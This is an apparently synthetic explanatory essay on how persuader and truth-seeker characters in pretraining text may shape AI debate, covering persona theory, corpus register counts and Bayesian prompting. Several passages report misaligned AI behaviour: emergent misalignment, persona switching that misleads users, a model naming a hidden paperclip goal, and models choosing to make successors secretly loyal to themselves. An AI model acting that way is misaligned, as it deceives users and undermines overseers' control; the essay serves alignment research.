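# Persuasive and truth-seeking characters in pretraining text, and which of them a judge's reward reaches

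## What does it mean to say that a model contains persuaders and truth-seekers?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of human writing, which includes sales pages and campaign speeches as well as textbooks and laboratory reports, so it can write like a salesman or like a careful scientist. Which of them appears depends on the prompt, meaning the text that a user or developer supplies, and on any further training. The difference matters for AI debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue before a judge whose verdict sets their rewards. A model can already write as many kinds of speaker before debate training begins. It is an open question whether the rewards then strengthen its tendency to write like speakers who try to get the matter right or like those who are merely good at winning agreement.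 The answer may depend partly on the text the model learned from.

### From raw text to an assistant

Developers build such a model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model. To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

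Given a question, a base model may produce an answer, or it may produce five more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They put conversations into a fixed script format, with one part for the user and one for the assistant, and adjust the model's weights until the assistant's lines are closer to what they want. In some of this training, the model imitates good examples. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to one request, a person or a scoring program rates them, and the update makes the highly rated answers more probable and the others less so.

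The update works on answers the model has written. A kind of answer that never appears in the samples gets no reward, however well it would have scored, though it may appear later if other updates make it more likely.

### Why a text predictor needs characters

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains why a model trained to predict tokens would also model the people who wrote them. People write with beliefs about the world and desires they hope the text will serve. These give rise to an intention to communicate something, and that intention gives rise to the wording. The model receives only the wording, but the first half of a document carries information about its author's beliefs and aims, which also shape the second half. A model that infers them therefore predicts the text better. Andreas gives the example of a text that starts to list the evidence that rutabagas are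 sentient. Almost nobody believes this, but a plausible continuation still depends on what else a person who did believe it would be likely to say.

Andreas also ran a miniature version, using an imaginary encyclopedia written by three equally large groups of authors. One group believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and no label. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% fitted only an author who believes everything. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal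 state for A articles, it produced A propositions 89% of the time.

So the network learned to distinguish the authors without labels, and it reproduced them in roughly the same proportions as in the committee. Real text is much messier, and Andreas stresses that real models infer authors only partially and often fail.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) supplies much of the vocabulary, describing a chatbot as playing a role, with the training text as its stock of archetypes. Unlike an actor, who studies one part in advance, a language model maintains a distribution over characters, which the conversation narrows. The paper compares this to a game of 20 questions in which a chatbot is asked to think of an object, answers questions about it, and reveals it at the end. If you regenerate that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object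 that fits all the earlier answers equally well. It had not settled on one object before the reveal, but had only narrowed the set of candidates, and the same goes for its character. Shanahan and colleagues take this picture of a simulator and its many simulated characters from the pseudonymous writer janus, who set it out in 2022.

A model contains a persuader, in a fairly modest sense, if it can write a persuader's text and tends to do so after the right opening. The aim to persuade belongs to the character, as ambition belongs to Macbeth. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the model has no true voice of its own beneath the characters.

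### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turn these ideas into an account of where AI assistants come from. The paper appeared on the alignment blog of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, which they call "personas", including real people, fictional people, and AI systems from life and from films, and that post-training then elicits and refines one of these, the Assistant. They don't claim the idea is original, and they credit Andreas, janus, and Shanahan and colleagues, among others.

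According to the persona selection model, pretraining produces a probability distribution over what the Assistant might be like (helpful, rude, manipulative), and each post-training example then acts as evidence. Training on a request and its response adds weight to the hypotheses under which the Assistant would respond that way and reduces the weight of those under which it would not. The result is still a distribution, so a later prompt can shift it again.

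Marks and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence. One is how narrow training generalizes. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as though it were the nineteenth century, saying that the United States has 38 states, for example. A person who uses those names probably lived then, though nothing about birds themselves implies that answer. Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code behaves maliciously in other contexts, fits the same pattern. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model responded in German, even though it had no example to copy.

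The behavioural evidence consists of oddities that developers had no reason to train for. A Claude model explaining why humans crave sugar refers to "our ancestors". Another, running a vending business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with half a sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model finished the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips, the stock example of what a runaway AI would pursue.

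Finally, interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a network, have found internal features that are active on ordinary human text showing sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm. Injecting one of these features into the model's activations makes the Assistant show the same trait, so post-training seems to reuse much of what the model learned in pretraining.

The generalization results are the strongest evidence, because researchers changed the training and observed what followed. A phrase like "our ancestors" could be a habit of wording with no character behind it. Marks and colleagues point out that current tools may be better at reading inherited features than newly learned ones, which would make the internal evidence look more favorable to their theory than it should. The main experiments also predate the 2026 statement of the model, so the model explains their results after the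 fact.

The paper leaves open how complete its account is. At one extreme, the network has no goals of its own, and all goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant. At the other, the network has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. The paper also describes a possibility in between, in which a simple mechanism selects characters. Suppose a model can write as Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn a version of Alice who lies. It might instead switch to Bob for those questions, which would mislead the user without any character lying, because Bob honestly does not know. Debate training could in principle teach a model to do the same thing, switching on each question to whichever character sincerely holds the position most likely to win.

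Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, cautions that longer and more intensive post-training may make future AI systems less persona-like.

### Two manners of answering

Here, a persuader is a character who writes to win agreement, whether or not the claim is true. A truth-seeker is a character who writes to get the matter right, and who therefore states doubts and concedes good objections. Suppose each is asked whether vitamin C prevents colds. A persuader with tablets to sell might write, "Absolutely. Your immune system runs on vitamin C, generations of families have sworn by it, and a tablet costs less than a coffee. Why gamble on another winter?" A truth-seeker might write, "For most people, no. In trials, people who took it every day caught about as many colds as people who took a placebo, though their colds were slightly shorter. Marathon runners may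 be an exception, but the evidence for that comes from a few small trials."

Persuaders and truth-seekers can be hard to tell apart by tone. A doctor who has read the trials of a supplement may just say "No, save your money", without hedging, because the evidence on that point is good. A campaigner against the supplement industry may give the same correct answer, but would have given it whatever the trials had found. A better test is whether the speaker's answer would change if the facts were different. A single answer can't show this, so the test requires many questions with known answers, or observations of the same speaker on both sides of an issue.

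This causes two problems. First, researchers who sort training text usually do so by register, a variety of text defined by its situation and purpose, such as advertising, opinion or instruction. Register is only a proxy for character, since some opinion columnists are scrupulous and some textbook authors promote an agenda. Second, a judge can reward only the words it sees, not the aim behind them.

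In Andreas's terms, the two characters have different desires but may have the same beliefs. The tablet-seller may know exactly what the trials found, so giving a model more knowledge will not by itself turn its persuaders into truth-seekers.

### Debate as a training game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor to answer. Two agents receive a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries only to maximize its own chance of winning. After training, people can use an agent's opening answer without running the debate.

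In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge knows little about either place but does not need to, because the dispute has narrowed to a point the judge can settle.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues hope that, if this holds, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

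An analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they require, shows what the opponent is for. Let H be a judge who can only make quick checks, and q the question. With a single agent, the judge says yes if

∃x H(q, x),

that is, if there is some statement x that the judge accepts. With an opponent who replies, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

so that x has to survive every possible reply y. The single agent corresponds to the class NP, the problems whose solutions a quick check can confirm. A debate whose number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question corresponds to PSPACE, which contains NP and, on the usual assumption, much more. The honest side in the original scheme might have needed an exponential number of steps to make its case. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*,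 designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many.

The single-agent case corresponds in practice to consultancy, in which one AI system argues to the judge without an opponent. Researchers use consultancy as the baseline for debate, since any advantage of debate should come from the opponent. Consultancy is weak because, as the first formula shows, the consultant needs only some x that the judge accepts, and when H is a fallible human, that x may well be false.

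In 2018 Irving and colleagues could test debate only on images. Two players argued over which handwritten digit a picture showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a judge program that could not see the rest. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the players chose them; with four, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. But the players could not fake a pixel, and they were search programs that had not been trained on text. Later tests in natural language had mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that a 2022 study found that debate did not help judges, while a 2023 study on questions from the same reading test found that it did. The 2023 team attributed the difference to longer debates, a wider gap in knowledge between debaters and judge, and the judge's freedom to ask questions.

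Some of the rules suit a truth-seeker. Unlike lawyers, the agents may choose their side, and both may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues hope that this will bring out subtle arguments "rather than misleading salesmanship", and they want judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance and can justify it. But an agent that changes its answer loses. If Alice responds to Bali by saying that Hawaii is even better, Bob should win. That makes sense for perfect players, because a perfect Alice would have opened with Hawaii. For imperfect players, the rule penalizes conceding a good objection, which is one of the habits that define a truth-seeker.

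The 2018 argument is also about the equilibrium of training, the point at which neither agent can do better by changing its strategy. In that argument, agents begin at random and improve by playing each other, whereas a language model begins with every character it learned in pretraining. This difference might not matter if training always reached the equilibrium and there were only one. But Irving and colleagues concede that no practical system will reach optimal play, and that they know of no theory guaranteeing that self-play stably converges to it. If training stops short of the equilibrium, the characters the model started with can affect the result.

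### Four links from corpus to debater

For the training text to influence which character a trained debater ends up writing as, four things have to connect.

- **Share.** Some fraction of the training tokens comes from persuaders and some from truth-seekers. Most text may come from neither.
- **Salience.** A given prompt can bring up a character more or less strongly than its share alone would predict. Share and salience together produce the prior weight, which is the probability that the model writes as that character in response to that prompt before reward training starts.
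- **Reward.** The judge's verdicts give each character an average reward, and the difference between two such averages is the reward gap. It can favour either side, since a judge may see through a persuader or fall for one.
- **Change during training.** Reinforcement learning shifts probability towards whatever earned more. How far it gets depends on the prior weights, the reward gap, the length of training and, in many set-ups, a KL penalty, a term that charges the model for moving away from its starting policy (the model and its prompt as they stood at the outset).

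How strongly a prompt suggests a character can easily matter more than how common that character is in the training text. Andreas reports a test on questions chosen so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. A language model of that period answered about 38% truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully, and below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The model and its training text were the same each time. In the same way, a persuader who is rare in the corpus could be common in a debate if the prompt sounds like a debating contest.

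No published study appears to follow a single model through all four links, from a measured corpus to a debater trained on a judge's verdicts. There is direct evidence for some individual links, but the connections between them rest largely on analogy and simple mathematical models.

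## How much of the training text is persuasion, and how much is explanation?

Two large published counts suggest that between a tenth and a fifth of English web text openly promotes something. The share that explains something is less certain, at about 11% in one count and 29% in the other, mostly because the two use different definitions of explanation. Both counts sort web pages by register or by format, a closely related notion. Web pages make up most of the text that open language models learn from. No one seems to have published a count of persuasive and truth-seeking characters, so their shares have to be inferred from the registers.

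### Registers in the HPLT corpus

HPLT v2 is a public collection of web text in 193 languages, drawn from the Internet Archive and Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes regular copies of the web. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of tokens in each register, or type of text, in the English part. Informational description (wikis and information sites) has 695 billion tokens, narrative (news and blogs) 545 billion, informational persuasion (advertisements and commercial sites) 421 billion, opinion 416 billion, discussion forums 314 billion and how-to instructions 100 billion. Machine translations make up another 306 billion, and lyrics and transcribed speech together about 50 billion.

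These numbers don't have a clean total from which to calculate percentages, because one document may carry several labels or none. The nine main registers sum to 2,849 billion tokens, but that sum may count some documents two or three times. Descriptions of a thing or a person are a subregister of informational description, yet they have 781 billion tokens, more than the whole register. That can't happen if both figures follow the same counting rule.

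*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the corpus, is a better source for percentages because it counts mixed documents separately. In English, 10.8% of the text is labelled only as persuasion, 5.4% only as opinion, 27.1% only as informational description and 1.8% only as how-to. Another 23.6% has several labels and 2.5% has none. These are probably shares of documents, since the classifier labels whole documents. Persuasion could therefore appear in anywhere from about a tenth to about a third of the corpus, depending on how many of the mixed documents contain it.

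Opinion is about equal to persuasion in Myntti's token count, but only half as large as persuasion in Burchell's percentages. This may be because opinion pieces are longer than sales pages. Opinion may also usually appear mixed with something else, such as a news story or a product review.

Both sets of figures rest on one classifier, which Myntti's group at the University of Turku built by further training XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on hand-labelled web pages. The classifier estimates the probability that a page belongs to each register and assigns every register whose probability is at least 0.4. Its micro F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true labels it finds, averages 77% on the five languages used in this training and 66% on eleven others. Its errors may not cancel out. For example, if it mistook one informational page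 in twenty for a sales page, that alone would add 1.4 points to the 10.8%.

A register classifier may be especially unreliable on English sales pages. *Beyond the English Web* (Repo, Skantsi and colleagues, 2021) describes the hand-labelled collections behind this register scheme. Persuasion is among the four most common registers in the Finnish, French and Swedish collections but relatively infrequent in the English one, so a classifier would have had fewer English examples of it to learn from.

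Counts in other languages vary a lot. In *HPLT 3.0*, the next release of the HPLT corpus, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) found that narrative is usually the most common register, but that persuasion is as common or more common in the larger European languages, notably because of descriptions with intent to sell. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026), on South Slavic languages, reports that promotion makes up 12–20% of texts in Slovenian, Croatian and Bulgarian. Promotion is rarer in the related languages, and news makes up more than 70% of texts in Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin.

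The highest figure comes from people reading texts one at a time. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) combined 700 random web texts with 300 news articles and opinion pieces, and classed 331 of the 1,000 as advertising. If all 331 came from the random web texts, adverts made up 47% of that sample. But the dataset includes only texts of up to 6,000 characters, which favours adverts over long articles, and the figure is a share of texts, whereas a model learns from tokens.

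For the newer HPLT release, the team removed near-duplicates across the whole collection, where previously it had done so only within each crawl. The most frequent subregisters changed from blogs and encyclopedia articles to news reports and, in the larger languages, sales descriptions. Oepen and colleagues attribute this change to the deduplication, since the same Wikipedia pages appear in crawl after crawl. A developer who removes duplicates for efficiency may therefore also reduce the share of encyclopedic text.

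### Formats in Common Crawl

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 formats. Each page gets only its most prominent format, so the shares add up to 100%.

The researchers defined each format and had Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, label 80,000 pages. They then trained a 140-million-parameter model, small enough to run over the whole corpus, first on a million labels from a smaller Llama and then on the 80,000 from the large one. On test pages where the large model's confidence was at least 75%, the two models' labels matched 91.8% of the time, and 80.5% of the time for the format with the lowest agreement. The large model's own labels matched only 97% of the time when the researchers shuffled the order of the categories and examples, so the highest agreement to expect is a little below 100%.

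That score isn't comparable with the Turku classifier's lower 77%, because Wettig and colleagues measured agreement with Llama rather than with people. They also left out the fifth of pages on which Llama was unsure, which probably included a disproportionate share of the pages that mix selling with explaining.

Four of the 24 formats exist mainly to promote something, and five mainly to explain. The table totals each group, first for the unfiltered corpus and then after each of two quality filters. It also lists three formats that fit neither group.

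| Share of tokens (%), from Wettig and colleagues | Corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Organisational news | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Spam and ads | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Organisational "about" pages | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| **Promotional formats, sum** | **18.8** | **8.6** | **5.1** |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
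| Tutorials | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Documentation | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| **Explanatory formats, sum** | **11.3** | **34.4** | **21.1** |
| Nonfiction writing, including editorials | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |

Wettig and colleagues don't group the formats this way, and other groupings are possible. For example, product pages include university course descriptions, which hardly count as aggressive selling. Adding FAQs and customer-support pages to the explanatory formats would raise their total from 11.3% to 12.5%.

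Promotion outweighs explanation by about five to three in the unfiltered corpus, but in HPLT informational description and how-to pages make up 28.9% and persuasion only 10.8%. The promotional figures are compatible, since some of HPLT's mixed documents must also be promotional. The main difference is in how explanation is defined. A club's history or a staff member's profile would be informational description in HPLT, but Wettig and colleagues count a page as a knowledge article only if it has a neutral style and comes from a moderated platform or a reputable source. The narrower definition is probably the better guide to truth-seekers, because a staff profile contains very little weighing of evidence for a model to imitate.

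### What quality filters remove

Developers usually score each document in a corpus like this for quality and train only on the best. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used filter, is a small model trained to reproduce Llama-3-70B's ratings of how educational a page is. DCLM-fasttext is a simpler program that uses words and pairs of words to score how closely a text resembles a reference collection, made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Wettig and colleagues ran each filter on the same 200 billion tokens and kept the top-scoring 30 billion or so.

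Both filters reverse the balance, from five to three in favour of promotion to about four to one in favour of explanation. Based on the shares, the FineWeb-Edu filter keeps roughly 63% of the text in knowledge articles but only about 5% of the text on product pages.

But selling is only one kind of persuasion. Editorials belong to the nonfiction-writing format, along with essays, long reads, memoirs and obituaries, and FineWeb-Edu raises that format's share from 6.6% to 13.7%. If all of it counts as persuasion, filtering lowers the persuasive share of the corpus only from 25.4% to 22.3%. DCLM-fasttext also raises the share of comment sections from 8.3% to 12.4%. If those count as well, the persuasive share under that filter falls from 33.7% to 28.5%. These figures are certainly too high, since plenty of memoirs and forum posts aren't trying to convince anyone of anything. But they show how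 much a filter's apparent effect depends on whether persuasion includes arguing as well as selling.

Writing editorials is much closer to debating than writing advertisements is, because an editorial writer picks a side, gives evidence and answers objections. DCLM-fasttext also raises the share of pages about politics from 7.9% to 12.4% and doubles the share of transcripts, which include interviews, speeches and court hearings. The filters may therefore remove many of the persuaders who would be least useful in a debate and keep many of the most useful.

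Format shares also don't show which documents a filter selects within a format. Wettig and colleagues tested how much this selection matters by sampling pages at random in the same topic and format proportions that each filter produces. This recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's gain on benchmarks but only 35% of DCLM-fasttext's. DCLM-fasttext therefore gets most of its gain by selecting particular documents within each topic and format, and the table doesn't show which bloggers' posts it selects.

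Some marketing gets through as well. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small models to rate documents on 18 properties, including commercial bias on a five-step scale. They used these models to rate 10,000 documents from each of the five quality tiers in Nemotron-CC, a large English corpus. Even the tier labelled "high" contained documents with heavy commercial bias or pure marketing. This is to be expected from a single quality score, since a well-written mattress guide can teach the reader a good deal about springs and foam and still come from a company that sells one of the mattresses. Idahl and colleagues checked their ratings against another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, and not against people, so the two sets of ratings could share the same errors.

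Developers sometimes reduce commercial content directly. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), a report on a language model for businesses, reports that advertisements and lifestyle, entertainment and sports news made up most of the text its developers sampled from open web datasets. They reduced the share of advertising and low-value news, kept the text on technology, science and general knowledge, and raised the share from specialist fields such as finance, law, manufacturing and healthcare. They also dropped every text that scored below 0.6 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. Advertising can therefore make up a very different share of a finished training set than of the web.

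### Why a register is a poor guide to character

The largest format in Wettig's corpus is the personal blog, at 22.9%. The format includes both a blogger who spends three posts working out why the sourdough failed, tries it at two temperatures and admits to still being unsure, and a blogger who has decided that seed oils cause most diseases and collects whatever supports this. If a fifth of blog text came from persuaders, blogs would add 4.6 percentage points to the persuaders' share of the corpus. If three fifths did, they would add 13.7. The difference between these two guesses is larger than the gap between the promotional and explanatory formats, and no one has measured how much blog text actually comes from persuaders.

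Other labels have the same problem. Wettig's scheme files a fair-minded column under nonfiction writing and a one-sided research paper under academic writing, so the table counts the paper as explanation. The definitions are part of the difficulty, because a knowledge article needs a neutral style, and style is the easiest thing for a persuader to copy.

*Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) provides some direct evidence by comparing a collection of mainstream news with one from propagandist outlets. Opinion pieces make up more than three quarters of the propagandist collection, so an article's being opinion is some evidence that it comes from a propagandist outlet. But they are also a substantial part of the mainstream collection. If opinion made up 80% of propagandist articles and 30% of mainstream ones, and nine in ten articles were mainstream, then 77% of all opinion pieces would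 come from mainstream outlets. A filter that removed opinion pieces to exclude propagandists would then remove mostly mainstream articles.

The researchers also used a separate classifier to count persuasion techniques, and found more of them in the propagandist articles. They note that more than 90% of that collection is opinion or satire, which is consistent with the higher count. The difference may again largely reflect genre, even though counting techniques looks like a more direct measure of character.

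A better approach would be to score the traits of each passage and ignore the page's label. Idahl's commercial-bias scale comes closer to this, because it rates whether a sales interest has distorted a document separately from what kind of document it is. But it covers only commercial motives, so a political party's pamphlet could get the best possible score.

Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) showed in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* that the method works at scale for a quite different trait, storytelling. They measured it in Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens. They split narrative into 11 dimensions, such as conflict and how far the text follows one character's point of view, and labelled about 400 passages by hand. They then had a language model label 25,000 more, trained a small classifier on those, and ran it over about 13 million passages.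 Narrative qualities varied so much within each source that Johnson and colleagues consider decisions about whole sources too coarse.

Someone could use the same procedure to score passages for stated doubts, conceded objections or reported evidence against the author's own side. These are habits rather than aims, so a clever persuader could fake them, but they are closer to character than categories such as "blog" or "product page". The main difficulty would be getting people to agree on how to label passages. When Czech speakers checked texts for HPLT 3.0, one marked 34% as unnatural and another marked 1%. Whether an author is arguing in good faith seems, if anything, harder to judge than whether a text sounds natural.

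### Books, PDFs, code and machine-written text

Developers usually combine web pages with other sources. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), an audit of six training corpora, lists books, code, papers, forums and social media among the sources in Dolma. Some well-known sources are tiny next to the web. The Wikipedia release in that audit has 4.3 billion tokens, while RefinedWeb, a filtered web corpus, has 600 billion. Adding Wikipedia once to a corpus of that size would raise the share of encyclopedic writing by less than one percentage point.

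PDFs are a more serious omission. They are only about 0.6% of the files in Common Crawl, but Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* extracted three trillion tokens from them, more than the nine HPLT registers combined. In German text, Idahl and colleagues rated 21.4% of PDF documents excellent in quality, against 2.4% of web documents, and found about twelve times as much content with analytical reasoning in the PDFs. A developer who adds a lot of PDFs is probably adding explainers, though reports from lobbying groups are often PDFs too.

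Code contains few speakers of either kind, so it lowers the shares of persuasion and explanation by the same proportion. If a quarter of a training set is code, each share falls by a quarter and the ratio between them stays the same. Court hearings and competitive debates look most like AI debate, but the published counts include them only within larger categories. A single hearing can contain two advocates with assigned sides and a judge who has to weigh their arguments. Wettig's scheme groups transcripts of hearings with podcasts, lectures and film dialogue, which together make up 2.5%, and neither scheme has a label for competitive debating.

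Burchell and colleagues removed only a little machine-written text from HPLT v2, because it is hard to detect. Other developers add it on purpose, by having a model rephrase web documents or write new instructions and conversations. One such collection, SYNTH, accounts for about 78 million of the documents that Idahl and colleagues annotated. If a model rewrites a sales page as questions and answers, the claims about the product may remain, but a helpful assistant's voice may replace the salesman's. Counts based on the original page would then be accurate for the claims but not for the character making them.

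*ModernELECTRA* (2026), a November paper on a compact model that classifies text, lists its training sources in full, which allows a rough estimate. In the first and by far the largest of three training stages, 79% of the tokens come from FineWeb-Edu, 4.1% from educational PDFs and 0.8% from news. By the last stage, FineWeb-Edu's share falls to 5.8% and that of the PDFs rises to 20%. If Wettig's filtered shares held for the FineWeb-Edu part, promotional formats would make up about 7% of the first stage and explanatory ones about 27%. The real figures will differ, because Wettig and colleagues set their own cutoff when they applied the filter, and the estimate leaves out the other fifth of the tokens. The estimate is also for a classifier, which doesn't have to write in anyone's voice.

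## How does a share of the text become a chance of speaking?

The chance that a model writes as a persuader depends on the persuaders' share of the corpus and on how well the prompt it is continuing fits them compared with other characters. Even an exact count of the persuaders would therefore not be enough to calculate that chance. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, combines the share with the fit.

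### The odds after a prompt

For a model that has learned the statistics of its training text perfectly, the rule is

P(persuader | prompt) / P(truth-seeker | prompt) = [P(persuader) / P(truth-seeker)] × [P(prompt | persuader) / P(prompt | truth-seeker)].

The left side is the odds that a persuader rather than a truth-seeker writes what follows the prompt. The first bracket is the ratio of their shares of the text. The second is how many times more likely the prompt's words are in a persuader's text than in a truth-seeker's, and salience enters the equation through this ratio.

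In an example with invented numbers, persuaders write twice as much of the corpus as truth-seekers, and the prompt is "Why everyone over fifty should take a daily vitamin", which is five times as likely in a persuader's text as in a truth-seeker's. The odds in favor of a persuader are 2 × 5, or 10 to 1. With no other characters, the model would write as a persuader 91% of the time. The user then adds a second line, "Three of the five trials found no benefit, so I will begin with those." A truth-seeker who has written the first line is 40 times as likely to continue with the second as a persuader who has written the first. The odds become 10 ÷ 40, or 1 to 4, and the persuader's chance falls to 20%.

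Halving the persuasion in this corpus, which would be a large filtering project, would lower that 20% to 11%. Deleting the second line of the prompt instead would raise it to 91%. Real text also contains many other characters, which lower the probability of these two but don't change the odds between them.

The same arithmetic explains how a rare character can become the most likely speaker. Suppose one document in 10,000 is a patent, and the phrase "What is claimed is:" appears in every patent but in only one in ten million other documents. After that phrase, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the text is a patent. Even a common character's odds don't rise after a phrase that all the others use just as often.

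*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes prompting in much the same way. On its account, a good predictive model works backwards from the prompt to what most likely produced it. The paper stresses that a user can condition a model only on the observation that certain text exists, not on what the text reports being true. This is a problem for anyone who tries to get a truth-seeker by asking for one. The line "The following is an honest, unbiased review" picks out documents that contain such a line, many of which are probably adverts, so the ratio for that line could well favour the persuader.

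### Do real models follow the rule?

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) works out a mathematical version for an artificial corpus in which each document has a hidden concept. A model that fits this corpus exactly has to infer the concept to continue a document, and it does the same with a list of examples in a prompt. The paper proves that the model's predictions approach the best possible as examples accumulate, provided each example carries enough information about the concept to make up for the difference between prompts and ordinary documents.

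*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to speakers, and notes that a model matches human text exactly only in the ideal limit where its data is representative and its training is complete. The paper points to long narrative backstories as a way to hold a model to roughly one speaker. This fits the rule, since each line of a backstory can contribute another ratio.

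Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this on a small assistant model from Meta, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it whether it would say various statements, yes or no. Before each question, they showed it up to 128 others with the answers that a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist, for example, would give. Taking logarithms turns the rule's multiplication into addition, and their equation is

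log odds = b + γN^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples, b is the log odds before any examples, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α discounts later examples. With α = 0, this is the plain rule. If α were 0.5, a hundred examples would count for only as much as ten under the plain rule.

The researchers also steered the model by adding a vector to its internal activations to push it towards the character. This added another term to the log odds, proportional to the steering strength. When they fitted the equation at some strengths and used it to predict the model's answers at others, the predicted and actual answers had a correlation of 0.98.

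The equation implies that a character's chance of speaking can change suddenly. If a character starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, doubling the odds five times raises its chance only to 3%. Five more doublings raise it to 51%, and another five to 97%. Two prompts that differ by a few lines can therefore produce different characters if they fall on opposite sides of the crossover at even odds.

This is good evidence for the second bracket of the rule, with a correction for later examples. It doesn't test the first bracket, because Bigelow and colleagues estimated b from the model's answers and did not compare it with any count of the training text.

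### What one per cent of the corpus can do

To test the first bracket, researchers have to train models on different corpora and compare them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* for a different pair of characters, the well-behaved AI and the misbehaving one. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. For some models, they added synthetic articles, textbook chapters and stories in which an AI faces a tempting decision and makes either an aligned or a misaligned choice. The added texts made up about 1% of the tokens. For another model, they removed most discussion of AI.

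They then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 2,671 two-way choices, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The synthetic documents covered similar situations. The table gives the results before and after the models all received the same assistant training.

| Training text | Misaligned choices before assistant training (%) | After (%) |
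|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7 | 41.0 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9 | 31.4 |
| Good examples, throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| Good examples, last tenth of training only | 6.0 | 20.2 |
| Good examples, in an extra final 1% | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Bad examples, throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Bad examples, last tenth of training only | 67.2 | 46.8 |
| Bad examples, in an extra final 1% | 73.5 | 47.5 |

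Good examples throughout training cut the odds of a misaligned choice about eightfold. The rate of such choices also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 further questions for which the researchers had written no documents. The examples made up only 1% of the text, but their effect depends on their share of the texts that fit the prompt. Few web pages describe an AI designing its own successor, so a modest number of new documents can outnumber them.

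But a simple count can't explain the effect of the bad examples. If the model were matching frequencies, a fall from 45% to 9% would mean that the new documents outnumbered the old matching ones by four to one. The same quantity of bad examples should then have raised the rate to about 89%. The rate rose to only 51%, and on the further questions it did not rise at all.

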